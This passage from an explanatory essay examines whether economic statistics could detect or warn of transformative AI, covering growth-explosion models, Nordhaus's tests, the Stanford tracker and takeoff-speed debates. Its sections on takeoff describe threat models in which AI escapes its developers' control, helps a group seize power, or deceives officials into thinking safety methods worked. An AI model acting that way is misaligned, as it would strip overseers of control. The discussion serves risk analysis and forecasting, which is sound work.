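The simple formula is accurate enough at today's level of savings. But it would miss most of the gain if AI came to do most work, and it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Acemoglu's estimate therefore assumes that AI remains a tool for a small share of tasks, so it can't be used as evidence that AI will remain one.

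## Tests for an approaching growth explosion

If machines could do nearly all tasks, growth might keep accelerating instead of settling at a slightly higher rate. Economists call this a growth explosion or an economic singularity, and some have looked for early signs of it in national statistics.

### Growth when machines replace labor

In a standard growth model, production needs both machines and workers:

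Y = (A × K)^a × L^(1 − a)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, A is their quality, L is labor and a is capital's share of income, here 0.4. If the stock of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32), because there are no extra people to work with the new machines. Each further investment adds less, and in the long run output grows only if the machines get better. If their quality improves by 3 percent a year, output eventually grows by 3 × a ÷ (1 − a), or 2 percent a year.

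Now suppose machines can do everything without workers:

Y = A × K

Doubling the stock of machines now doubles output, which pays for twice as many new machines. If people invest a share s of output and machines never wear out, then:

growth of output = s × A + growth of A

Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces 30 cents of output a year and people invest 20 percent of output:

| | Workers still needed | Machines alone |
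|---|---|---|
| Machines never improve | 0% a year | 6% a year |
| Machines improve by 3% a year | 2% a year | 9% at first, 14% after 20 years, 23% after 40 |

In the bottom right case growth accelerates although technology improves at a constant pace.

Real economies may lie between these two cases. Where they lie depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase machines per worker when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labor. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income rises as machines improve, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, capital's share falls, and labor increasingly limits growth.

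*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) simulates an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Capital eventually receives nearly all income, but wages rise rapidly too, because workers never become fully replaceable. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse.

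### Nordhaus's six tests

In a 2021 journal article, Nordhaus derived six tests from this mechanism and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | Close to 1, possibly on either side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
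| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Ever faster rise in capital relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of computers, software and similar assets in total capital | A slow rise, though not for computer equipment | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from information technology that show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad speedup | Negative |

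Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and estimated how far off it was. In the simulation, growth passed that rate when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. At its recent pace, the actual share would reach that level around 2100, and the share of information capital would take more than a century. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

The conclusion was reasonable for the technology of the time, but the extrapolation assumes that future machines will replace labor no more easily than past ones did. If a company released software tomorrow that could do any office job, the elasticity of substitution might jump, and the trend from 2000 to 2015 would be of little use for predicting the next decade. The positive results are also hard to interpret, because Nordhaus did not know why the capital share was rising and noted that housing or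 measurement error might explain much of it.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs similar tests every month in its Transformation Tracker. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also dropped unmeasured productivity because no regular series exists, though it hopes to add one.

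The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. In the example above, each dollar's worth of machines produces 30 cents of output at first and 54 cents after 20 years, so the ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.8. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise because he adjusted capital for quality, so a machine that is twice as good counts as two.

The lab added output growth, interest rates, energy use and a measure of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain. To decide whether an indicator is unusual, it uses a simulation:

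1. It fits a straight-line trend to data that usually start in 1997 and end in 2019, allowing for deviations that persist for a while.
2. It generates many artificial histories from that trend and refits the trend to each, to account for uncertainty about the trend itself.
3. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 trend level.
4. It compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated values.

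An average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence. At or below the 20th percentile, the evidence is contradictory, and anything else is neutral. The readings of July 1, 2026 were:

| Group | Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output | Neutral |
| | TFP | Neutral |
| | Labor productivity | Neutral |
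| Capital's income | Capital share | Strong |
| | Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| | The same, highest of any industry | Neutral |
| Makeup of the capital stock | Information processing equipment as a share of equipment | Mild |
| | Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| | Software and research as a share of fixed assets | Strong |
| Energy | Energy consumption | Neutral |
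| | Electricity generation | Mild |
| Interest rates | Ten-year rate after inflation | Mild |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Only the interest rate reading, which was originally neutral, has changed since the lab first published its readings.

### Old trends and overlapping indicators

Both strong readings come from series that continued a long upward trend. A continued trend counts as evidence because the simulations hold each indicator at its 2010 level. Suppose a capital share rises by 0.3 percentage points a year and reaches 40 percent in 2010. If the simulated values have a standard deviation of 2 points, their 95th percentile is 43.3 percent. On its existing trend, the share passes that level in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and reaches 44.8 percent in 2026. If the simulations also continued the trend, 44.8 percent would be in the middle of their range for 2026.

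The lab chose this method because it counts the persistence of such trends as evidence. That is defensible, since a capital share on its way to 100 percent has to keep rising. But most of the fall in the labor share came before generative AI, so the trend evidently has other causes and could well continue without transformative AI. Suppose the chance of a continued rise is 95 percent if transformative AI is near and 80 percent if it is not. Seeing the rise should then increase a 20 percent estimate that transformative AI is near to only about 23 percent.

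Six of the 12 indicators gave mild or strong evidence. If all 12 were independent and had stayed around their 2010 levels, six or more would give such evidence only about 2 percent of the time. But the indicators overlap. Output per hour usually rises when output does, and all three measures of the capital stock use the same national accounts. If instead the indicators within each of the five groups moved together, at least three of the five groups would give such evidence about 6 percent of the time. The overlap also weakens the case against transformation, because the three neutral growth readings are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

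Investment in data centers could explain several of the mild readings. Carollo and colleagues find that this investment has climbed sharply, partly because companies expect demand for AI to grow, while AI's effect on national productivity still appears small. Data centers need computers and electricity, and borrowing to build them can push up interest rates. These indicators may therefore reflect investors' hopes for AI more than anything AI has done. Economists also disagree about which way a growth explosion would move interest rates. The Stanford lab expects them to rise, because capital would earn more and people who expected to be rich would save less. Nordhaus expected them to fall to zero as superintelligent machines multiplied.

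The supply chain measure is probably the most specific test of the mechanism. Suppose a server sells for $1,000, and the manufacturer pays $200 in wages, keeps $300 as a return on capital and spends $500 on parts. If half the price of the parts ultimately goes to capital, capital's share of the server's price is 55 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making more machines without human labor. In electronics, the share has been flat or has slightly declined, which is hard to reconcile with a growth explosion already under way.

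### What GDP could miss

Growth might also look normal because GDP misses much of what AI changes. Khanna (2026) writes in *Now you see it, now you don't* that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics.

Phil Trammell, an economist who works on the tracker, emphasizes new goods. Suppose people each spend $100 a year on existing goods, and a company introduces a pill that prevents cancer for $10 a year. They buy it and spend $10 less on other things. Each person still spends $100 and the prices of the old goods haven't changed, so real GDP stays the same. If people would have paid $60 for the pill, each is $50 better off, but GDP doesn't include that gain. Statisticians can count later price cuts below $10, but not the drop from $60 to $10, because nobody could buy the pill before.

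The economist Tom Cunningham points to unpaid and non-market services. If AI takes over the five hours a week that someone spends organizing a parent's care, GDP doesn't change, because nobody paid for that work before or after. American statisticians mostly measure the output of public services by its cost, so a public school that teaches twice as much on the same budget adds nothing to measured growth.

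These arguments show that AI could greatly improve people's lives while GDP grew at an ordinary rate. They are less convincing for a full growth explosion, which would also require rapid investment in machines, buildings and power plants, which GDP counts. Physical measures such as electricity generation avoid the problem of pricing new goods, but they can miss gains in efficiency. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since one of the first electronic computers.

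### Tasks that are hard to automate

A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, as the economist Charles Jones points out in a passage quoted in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Yet the American economy kept growing by about 2 percent a year. Trammell's argument suggests that GDP left out part of the gain. Jones argues that the gain itself was limited, because production also depends on tasks that computers can't do.

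Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. This is the O-ring argument applied to the whole economy. If tasks complement one another about as strongly as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and workers don't change tasks, output relative to its starting level is:

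output = 1 ÷ (m ÷ q + 1 − m)

Here m is the share of tasks that machines do, and q is the factor by which the output of those tasks has grown.

| Tasks automated | q = 10 | q = 100 | No limit on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If half of all tasks are automated, even infinitely good machines only double output. Data on consumer spending give this view some support. Nordhaus found that, across 89 categories of American spending between 1929 and 2012, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of budgets. The economy therefore shifted a little toward goods whose production was improving slowly, but this reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

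*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a growth model around weak links and fits it to American history. An early version projected that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026). The results depend heavily on the speed of automation. In the model's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which itself predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation sooner.

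Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard theory allows explosive growth and think that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would require five things at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on scarce resources or human company.
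- Firms invest enough, and someone can afford to buy the output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all five would be only 17 percent. But they are probably not independent. AI that automated research could also speed up automation elsewhere and help defend against cyberattacks, which would raise the combined chance above 17 percent.

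Weak links also limit the level of output more directly than its growth. With 90 percent of tasks automated, output in the table can rise at most tenfold. Moll and Imas calculate that a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year. So even an economy with permanent weak links could grow explosively for a while if automation came quickly enough.

Automating the last tasks raises output the most. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one on an aircraft doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots altogether. In the table, if machines do 100 times as much as before, automating the last 1 percent of tasks raises output from 50 to 100 times its starting level. An economy that has automated most of its work could therefore still produce far less than it would if it automated the rest.

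## Whether the statistics could warn in time if AI advanced very fast

Some researchers expect AI to go from having little economic effect to far exceeding human ability within a few years, or even months, a transition they call takeoff. In a slow takeoff, employment and output would change a great deal before AI became dangerous, so governments could react to the figures. In a fast one, the figures might still look ordinary when it was already too late for governments to react.

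### The condition for a warning

Economically useful AI can do enough work to change national statistics once firms adopt it. Decisive AI could take the future out of most people's hands, for example by escaping its developers' control or by helping a small group seize power. The statistics can give a useful warning only if:

time between useful and decisive AI > lag of the statistics + time needed to act

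Suppose the lag is two years, as in the insurance example, and governments need another two years to pass a law and enforce it. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy gives a range for how much time they might have. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He thought that by the end of that period, AI could very likely disempower humanity if it tried. His median estimate was three years, with a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

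| | Ten-year gap | Three-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Useful AI exists | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Statistics show its effect | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Government action takes effect | January 2031 | January 2031 |
| Decisive AI exists | January 2037 | January 2030 |
| Result | Six years to spare | One year too late |

Davidson's estimates imply a little over a 40 percent chance that the gap exceeds four years. He said his probabilities were still changing a lot, so this is only a rough guide.

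In the three-year case, removing the six-month statistical lag would still leave three and a half years of delay, so governments would also have to act faster. They could, for instance, pass a law in advance that takes effect when an agreed statistic crosses a threshold.

The warning might come earlier than the table suggests, because 20 percent is a late starting point. Davidson calculated that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and much smaller effects should be detectable. American payroll records already show a gap in young workers' employment. But governments need a convincing signal, and economists still disagree about how much of that gap AI caused, more than a year after the first study of it.

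### Christiano's case that growth comes first

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that the world economy would change dramatically before AI became decisive. The argument has five main premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will be almost as useful, because developers try to make every version as useful as they can. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and made enormous profits in the meantime.
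3. Today's AI is slow to deploy and extremely powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so AI in between will take an intermediate time.
4. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.
5. The gap between very powerful and extremely powerful AI is probably years, rather than months or decades.

Christiano concluded that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and this became a common definition of slow takeoff. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. If growth jumped to that rate in January 2030, statisticians would know by early 2031. The first one-year doubling could begin no earlier than 2034, so governments would have about three years to act.

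AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested the pattern on estimates of world output going far back into prehistory. Before output doubled in a given number of years, it had almost always doubled within four times as many years. One exception was the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, before which output had never doubled within 4,000 years, and there was probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The estimates for such early periods are very rough, but the older exception coincides with the start of agriculture, one of the two transitions Karnofsky used to define transformative AI. The other, the Industrial Revolution, fits Christiano's pattern.

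Christiano's pattern is hard to reconcile with a very early takeoff. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2029, the pattern would require world output to double between January 2025 and January 2029. If output grew by about 3 percent in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. People who expect decisive AI by then therefore usually expect the pattern to fail.

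In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, mainly attacks the second premise. A small difference in design can make a huge difference in results. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio between their numbers. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons become:

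- with a factor of 0.999: 1,000 × 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.05
- with a factor of 1.001: 1,000 × 1.001^10,000 ≈ 22 million

Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. He also notes that chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, though their brains have most of what human brains have. Christiano replies that companies select AI for usefulness, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology. He predicted in the debate that coding assistants would go from bad to slightly less bad and speed up programming a great deal before AI became decisive. Coding tools have since improved about as he described, which supports the first premise. World output has not accelerated, so it remains untested whether useful AI leads to fast growth.

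Yudkowsky also argues that regulation would limit AI's effect on growth. A vaccine designed in a day would still take much longer to reach patients, and AI that could build houses cheaply would still need permits. He therefore expects growth to stay near its trend until AI abruptly ends the world. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, likewise suggests that regulation could keep very capable AI from affecting GDP. Christiano concedes part of this, and thinks a very fast takeoff is likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research and then one day change their minds.

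The objection that regulation would slow AI's effects applies more to GDP than to employment figures. Few governments require permits to automate office work, so jobs in customer service or programming could fall long before AI changed housing or medicine. A reply to the forum post raises the example of computers replacing typists. A count of typists would have shown that change, while GDP would have been a poor measure of it.

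### Kokotajlo's case that loss of control could come first

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. What matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Growth and the point of no return both result from advances in AI, but they may require different capabilities and take different amounts of time:

- date growth speeds up = date AI can drive fast growth + time it takes to spread
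- date of no return = date AI can cause loss of control + time it needs to do so

Suppose AI that could drive fast growth exists in 2030 but takes four years to spread, while AI that could cause loss of control arrives in 2032 and takes one year to do so. Then the point of no return comes in 2033 and growth speeds up in 2034, even though the economically useful AI came first. The condition for a warning therefore has to include any delay between the arrival of AI that could cause loss of control and its effects, because that delay gives people extra time.

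Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect this order. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products, build factories and compete with established firms. AI also has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. An AI that costs $1 million a day would be too expensive for most jobs but could still be worth it to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist. And an AI with harmful goals might at first only have to persuade officials that its developers' safety methods had worked and that the people calling for more safeguards were paranoid.

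His historical example is European conquest. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone who waited for world output to accelerate before resisting European power would have acted too late.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew from 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, at nearly three times the annual rate of the previous five centuries. Population is a reasonable proxy for output in that period because living standards changed slowly. Kokotajlo replied that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

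He may have conceded too much. By the commenter's own figures, Spain's population growth rose only from 0.11 to 0.13 percent a year, although Spain conquered more of the Americas than Britain did in that period. A Mexican ruler with perfect statistics on Spain in 1500 would have seen nothing alarming. But one conquest by people with ships and guns is weak evidence of how quickly AI could take control of a modern state.

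Another objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so economic growth should speed up somewhat before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable acceleration might require automating about 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably do enough to cause at least one kind of catastrophe. This argument is strongest if AI can do those tasks but firms haven't adopted it yet. If firms automated 30 percent of all work over five years and put the freed workers to work on the same kinds of tasks, output would rise by 43 percent, or more than 7 percent a year on top of normal growth, and governments would notice within a year or two.

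He claims that the point of no return could easily come before growth speeds up, not that it must. He considers the market value of leading AI projects a much better measure than world output, since investors can react before the AI spreads.

Kokotajlo still thinks superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) is probably only a few years away, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a 2026 interview. His team has proposed "Plan A", which would slow development so that it took roughly a decade. Given the lags in the table above, that would be long enough for the statistics to provide a warning, but governments would have to agree to the slowdown before they had that warning.

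### How gradual progress can look sudden in GDP

Output could also jump without any jump in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part starts so small that it can grow rapidly for years with little effect on the total.

In the table, the rest of the economy starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year. AI output starts at 0.2 and either triples or grows tenfold every year.

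| Year | Rest of the economy | AI output, tripling | Growth of total | AI output, tenfold | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 0.6 | 3.4% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 106 | 1.8 | 4.1% | 20 | 20% |
| 3 | 109 | 5.4 | 6.3% | 200 | 145% |
| 4 | 113 | 16 | 12% | | |
| 5 | 116 | 49 | 28% | | |
| 6 | 119 | 146 | 61% | | |
| 7 | 123 | 437 | 111% | | |

When AI output triples each year, total output more than doubles between years 2 and 6, then doubles again in year 7. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but growth in year 3 is still no higher than in an ordinary boom in a fast-growing country. Year 4's growth of 12 percent would be hard to dismiss, but the figure would come out early in year 5, about two years before year 7. If governments need two years to act, they would have to start immediately.

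If AI output grew tenfold each year, total output would grow by only about a third over four years, then more than double in the next, year 3. The first alarming figure, 20 percent growth in year 2, would be published after year 3 had begun.

AI output grows at a steady rate in both cases, so a separate series for it would show the trend from the first year. That series would be ambiguous too, because a small industry can triple its sales for a year or two and then stall.

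A long reply to the post, evidently by Christiano, disputes this picture. He finds it easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before it becomes superintelligent. Even so, he had once given a 30 percent chance that output would double in one year before it doubled in four, and had since raised that to 40 or 50 percent, almost all of that in scenarios close to the boundary. He argues that simply adding the two sectors together probably makes takeoff look too sudden, because people and AI complement each other, so AI should raise output noticeably while people still do much of the work. New computers and power plants also take time to build. But AI may concentrate on AI research far more than people do, which would speed up progress while the rest of the economy had barely changed.

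### AI research automated inside a few companies

AI research is the work whose automation could shorten takeoff the most, and it is nearly invisible in labor statistics. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 10,000 researchers in the United States and automate everything they do. The country has about 160 million payroll jobs:

10,000 ÷ 160,000,000 ≈ 0.006%

If the companies dismissed all 10,000 in one month, the loss would be less than a fifth of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' recent 57,000-job revision to its September figure. But they might not dismiss anyone. A company whose researchers now supervise thousands of AI agents could keep the same payroll or even increase it.

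Productivity figures would not show the change either. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost, so ten times as much research for the same money would leave measured output unchanged. GDP would include the company's spending on computers, but the accounts would look the same whether the computers were used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI model.

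Such a change could be over before any statistic caught up. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If each interval is half the previous one, all the later doublings fit into one year:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

That is half the assumed lag of the statistics. Real research would run into limits, such as the supply of chips, so the doublings could not continue indefinitely. But even in Christiano's gradual scenario, the statistics would give a warning only if AI had already changed the wider economy by the time it doubled the speed of research.

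AI research might well be automated before most other work. Davidson's report gives weight to the possibility that it is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If so, AI would already have automated most AI research by the time it could automate 20 percent of tasks elsewhere. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports a warning from Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, that full automation of AI research could start a growth explosion within three years.

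Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, and then extremely advanced AI appears in a world much like today's. In the alternative, a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first drive growth and put many people out of work, and society has some time to learn how to handle them. The paper argues that the silent version gets too much attention, because current AI already seems close to being able to transform parts of the economy, technology rarely advances in large jumps, and adoption can be quick once a product is good enough.

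These are good reasons to expect some economic effects first, but those effects also have to be large and clear enough to persuade governments. OpenAI's figures on how much work its research staff give to AI agents are better evidence about this risk than any national employment series. But OpenAI chose to publish them, and a company that wanted to hide a breakthrough could stop publishing such figures.

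### The pace of organizational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will determine how fast society is transformed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies.

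Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If AI shortened discovery from four years to one and trials still took eight, a new drug would take nine years instead of twelve. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent. They want to find out, for example, whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing.

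If slow organizations delay every important effect of AI, the statistics have a good chance of giving a warning, because jobs and output would change over many years and a two-year lag would matter little. But if slow organizations delay only the economic effects and not decisive AI, the statistics become less useful, because the changes they measure come later while the danger does not. In the example with a point of no return in 2033, suppose economically useful AI took ten years to spread instead of four. Growth would speed up in 2040 instead of 2034, and the point of no return would still be 2033.

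Several economists expect this combination of fast progress in AI and slow growth. Moll and Imas think AI's rapidly increasing capabilities will affect growth only after long and variable lags. Economists surveyed in late 2025 and early 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than today's, but expected American GDP, total factor productivity and labor force participation to stay close to their historical trends. If they are right, ordinary figures in 2030 won't mean that AI has stopped advancing.

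Whether bottlenecks delay decisive AI depends largely on whether they slow AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of AI's ability to improve AI use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. They had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that people were still a bottleneck in AI research at the time of the test. The finding could soon be out of date, since the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, and the results could show progress toward automated research while payrolls and GDP still looked normal.

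## What flat or rising figures say about how near transformative AI is

Ordinary payroll and GDP figures are compatible with AI that is only a few years from transforming the economy, but they are still weak evidence against it. The rule for adjusting an estimate after seeing a signpost, known as Bayes' rule, can also be written with probabilities instead of odds:

new estimate = p × N ÷ (p × N + (1 − p) × F)

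Here p is the estimate before the figure comes out (the prior), N is the chance of seeing such a figure if transformative AI is near, and F is the chance of seeing it if transformative AI is far off.

### Weak and strong evidence

Take a prior of 30 percent, with "near" meaning within five years. The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Annual growth in output per hour below 3 percent has a 60 percent chance if transformative AI is near and an 85 percent chance if it is not:

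0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 23%

The table adds two faster rates of growth.

| Productivity growth | Chance if near | Chance if not | Overall chance | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 60% | 85% | 77.5% | 23% |
| 3% to 5% | 35% | 14.8% | 20.9% | 50% |
| 5% or more | 5% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 91% |

Flat figures change the estimate little and extreme ones change it a lot. The average of the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, always equals the prior, which here is 30 percent. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other. Anyone who would treat 5 percent growth as a strong sign of transformative AI therefore has to let ordinary growth lower their estimate at least slightly.

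The 91 percent estimate holds only if 5 percent growth is very rare without transformative AI. If rebounds from recessions and measurement errors produced such growth 2 percent of the time instead of 0.2 percent, the estimate would fall to 52 percent. A single quarter of fast growth is also not enough. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but by only 2.4 percent over the whole year, so 2026 belongs in the top row.

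### How the assumed lag changes the result

The chance of ordinary growth if transformative AI is near depends on how long AI takes to affect the statistics. Assume that if transformative AI is near, AI good enough to push growth out of its ordinary range appeared at some point in the last four years, with every date equally likely. With a lag of one year, its effect would already be visible in three cases out of four. In the fourth, growth would be ordinary 85 percent of the time, as it is without AI. For lags of up to four years:

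N = 0.85 × lag in years ÷ 4

| Lag | Chance of ordinary growth if near | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 10% |
| 2 years | 43% | 18% |
| 3 years | 64% | 24% |
| 4 years or more | 85% | 30% |

Ordinary growth cuts the estimate by two-thirds if the lag is one year, but it provides no evidence if the lag is four years or more.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that the lag for truly human-level AI would be very short, and that blaming slow diffusion is "cope" for what models still can't do. Firms already hire people all the time, and Patel argues that AI workers would be easier to take on, because they could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and the company could copy one that had already done well.

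This is a good argument that human-level AI had not arrived by late 2025, but it is less useful for judging how near such AI is. If AI is of limited use until it can learn on the job, and then spreads within months, the statistics will look ordinary until just before the transformation. Even with a short lag, flat figures help show how near transformative AI is only if AI becomes useful enough to change the statistics well before it becomes transformative. Kokotajlo, who thinks an AI takeover could come before growth speeds up, would also expect ordinary figures whether transformative AI was near or far off.

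### Economists' forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts that can replace some of the invented probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first on their overall expectations and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

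- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and can compress years of research into months or days. Robots can work in any home or factory.

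An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms need not have adopted it. On average, economists gave the scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. These are their median forecasts for 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in labor productivity per year | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
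| Labor force participation | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment, ages 20 to 24 | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

The rapid scenario would count as transformative AI by some capability-based definitions, but economists don't expect it to transform the economy by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow and uneven diffusion. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

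The unemployment rate can't distinguish slow from moderate AI progress, because the median forecast is the same for both. Labor force participation is hardly better. For the rapid scenario, economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts are 54.7 and 62.3 percent. That range includes both the median forecast for the slow scenario and the actual rate in November 2026, about 61.8 percent.

For GDP growth, the same range is 1.2 to 5.5 percent in the rapid scenario and 1 to 4 percent in economists' overall expectations. The institute calculates that differences between the rapid scenario and the other two account for only 5 percent of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.

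Its figures allow a rough calculation. Assume that growth follows a bell curve in each case, with an average of 3.4 percent under rapid progress and 2.4 percent otherwise, and standard deviations of 2 and 1.4 points. Starting from the economists' 14 percent, average growth over the five years would change the probability of rapid progress as follows:

| Average GDP growth, 2025–2029 | New probability of rapid progress |
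|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 6% | 57% |

Even five years of growth at 4 percent, about the average during the long boom from 1951 to 1973, would barely change the estimate. Of the statistics in the forecast table, the share of working hours that involve AI differs most between scenarios. But it measures adoption, and people can use AI for many hours without producing much more.

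These forecasts may understate how different the scenarios are. The institute suggests that respondents may have relied too much on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. Under rapid progress, AI experts expected growth of 3.7 percent for 2030 and 5.3 percent for 2050, compared with the economists' 3.3 and 3.5 percent. If the economists' forecast is too low, ordinary growth is stronger evidence against rapid progress than the calculation implies.

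The institute also found that economists disagree much more about what a given level of AI would do to growth than about how likely each scenario is. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters disagree mainly about AI's future abilities. If the institute is right, two economists with the same prior can draw different conclusions from the same GDP figure. But each scenario combines many abilities, so some of the apparent disagreement about growth may come from economists imagining different AI systems.

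### Two opposite errors

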